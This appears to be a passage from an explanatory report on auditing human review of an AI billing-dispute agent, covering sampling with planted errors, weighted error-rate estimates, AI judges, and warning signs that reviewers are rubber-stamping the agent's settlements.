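In the invented case, with a true error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 75%, reviewers would find two or three errors in a monthly sample on average, and none in about one month in ten. The manager could decide to investigate whenever they find five or more. That would happen by chance in about one month in 13 if the true rate stayed at 1%, and in about 80% of months if it rose to 3%. The manager should fix the threshold before seeing the results, as the FSB draft recommends where possible. In *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, the ICO similarly asks organisations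 to document the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate.

A budget of 2,000 could then cover 1,600 randomly chosen complex disputes, 300 routine ones and 100 planted errors. On average, reviewers would catch about 98 real errors a month instead of 120. But without the routine disputes and planted errors, the manager would not know whether reviewers were catching 75% of errors or 30%.

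The results of such a mixed sample need weighting. Suppose reviewers find 96 errors in the 1,600 complex disputes and two in the 300 routine ones. Dividing 98 by 1,900 gives an error rate of 5.2%, more than double the true figure, because most of the sample is complex. The correct calculation gives each kind its share of all disputes:

0.2 × (96 / 1,600) + 0.8 × (2 / 300) = 1.7%.

Dividing by the catch rate of 75% gives 2.3%, close to the true 2.4%.

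Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested weighted estimates of this kind on AI models' answers to exam questions. They grouped the answers by how confident the model was and checked 200 of them. The typical error in the estimate was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks. A sample meant to measure the overall error rate should therefore contain mostly routine disputes, but reviewing complex disputes catches more errors. The 300 routine reviews are a compromise between these two aims, and most of the uncertainty in the 2.3% estimate comes from them.

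False alarms can also distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of correct routine settlements, they will flag 1.74% of all routine settlements. Dividing that by 0.75 gives an error rate of 2.3% instead of 1%. Choi and colleagues correct for both missed errors and false alarms. Here, they would subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divide by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives (1.74 − 1) / (75 − 1), or 1%. With only a handful of flags a month, it is easier to have a specialist confirm each one before anyone counts it.

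Using an AI model to measure the error rate may not save any human work, because people have to check the AI judge first. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with a model being judged. Only six pairings needed fewer human checks than a direct audit, in which people measure the error rate themselves, and none did on questions that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human checks as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate.

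An AI judge can still help if it is more reliable on some kinds of dispute than on others, since people can then check fewer of the disputes it judges more reliably. But the reduction is modest, at most 12.9% of human reviews in an example in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026).

### Warning signs

If reviewers start rejecting fewer of the agent's settlements, the reason is as unclear as it was when radiologists came to reject fewer of an AI's flags. Suppose reviewers reject 3% of complex settlements after six months, down from 6%. If they now catch about 38 of 100 planted errors, down from 75, they have become careless. If they still catch 75, either the agent has improved or its remaining errors are subtler than the planted ones. A specialist could tell which by reviewing some approved settlements from scratch.

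The FSB draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, and those who override it so often that something must be wrong with the agent. An average can hide both patterns. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from employers' use of automated scores for job applicants. Hiring managers with many applications concentrated on the top scorers, and either rubber-stamped the low scores or did not look at them. In the billing case, reviewers might read every large refund closely and approve every refusal without checking it. The manager should therefore compare catch rates for wrong refunds and wrong refusals.

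Very short review times are another bad sign. If it takes three minutes just to read the request, the record and the log, a reviewer who approves complex settlements in 40 seconds is not reading them. The software can also record whether the reviewer opened the account record. A fast review isn't always careless, since an experienced person may need only seconds to see that a late fee was wrong. Comparing how many planted errors fast and slow reviewers catch is more informative than review times alone.

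The cause may be the workload. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 reviews a month take 500 hours, which would occupy more than three people working full time. If the company employs two reviewers and rewards them for clearing the queue, they will have to hurry. The FSB draft suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions instead.

Catching an error helps only if someone corrects it. If reviewers catch 120 wrong settlements but staff correct only 96, the company loses as much as if it had cancelled 400 reviews. The manager should therefore count corrected accounts rather than rejected settlements. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The manager can also use this log to find common causes, such as a discontinued tariff behind 30 of the 120 errors.

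Finally, the review form should offer "cannot tell" as well as "right" and "wrong". The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a reviewer to be able to say honestly, before release, "I am responsible for this." A reviewer who can't see whether the company has already returned a payment can't honestly say that. If nobody has chosen "cannot tell" in 2,000 reviews, reviewers are probably guessing when information is missing, and they will usually guess that the agent was right.

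The manager can test this by removing the account record from 20 disputes that depend on it and counting how many reviewers notice. If reviewers instead choose "cannot tell" 200 times in a month, and 150 of those disputes depend on what a salesperson promised by phone, the company should add the call recordings to what reviewers receive.
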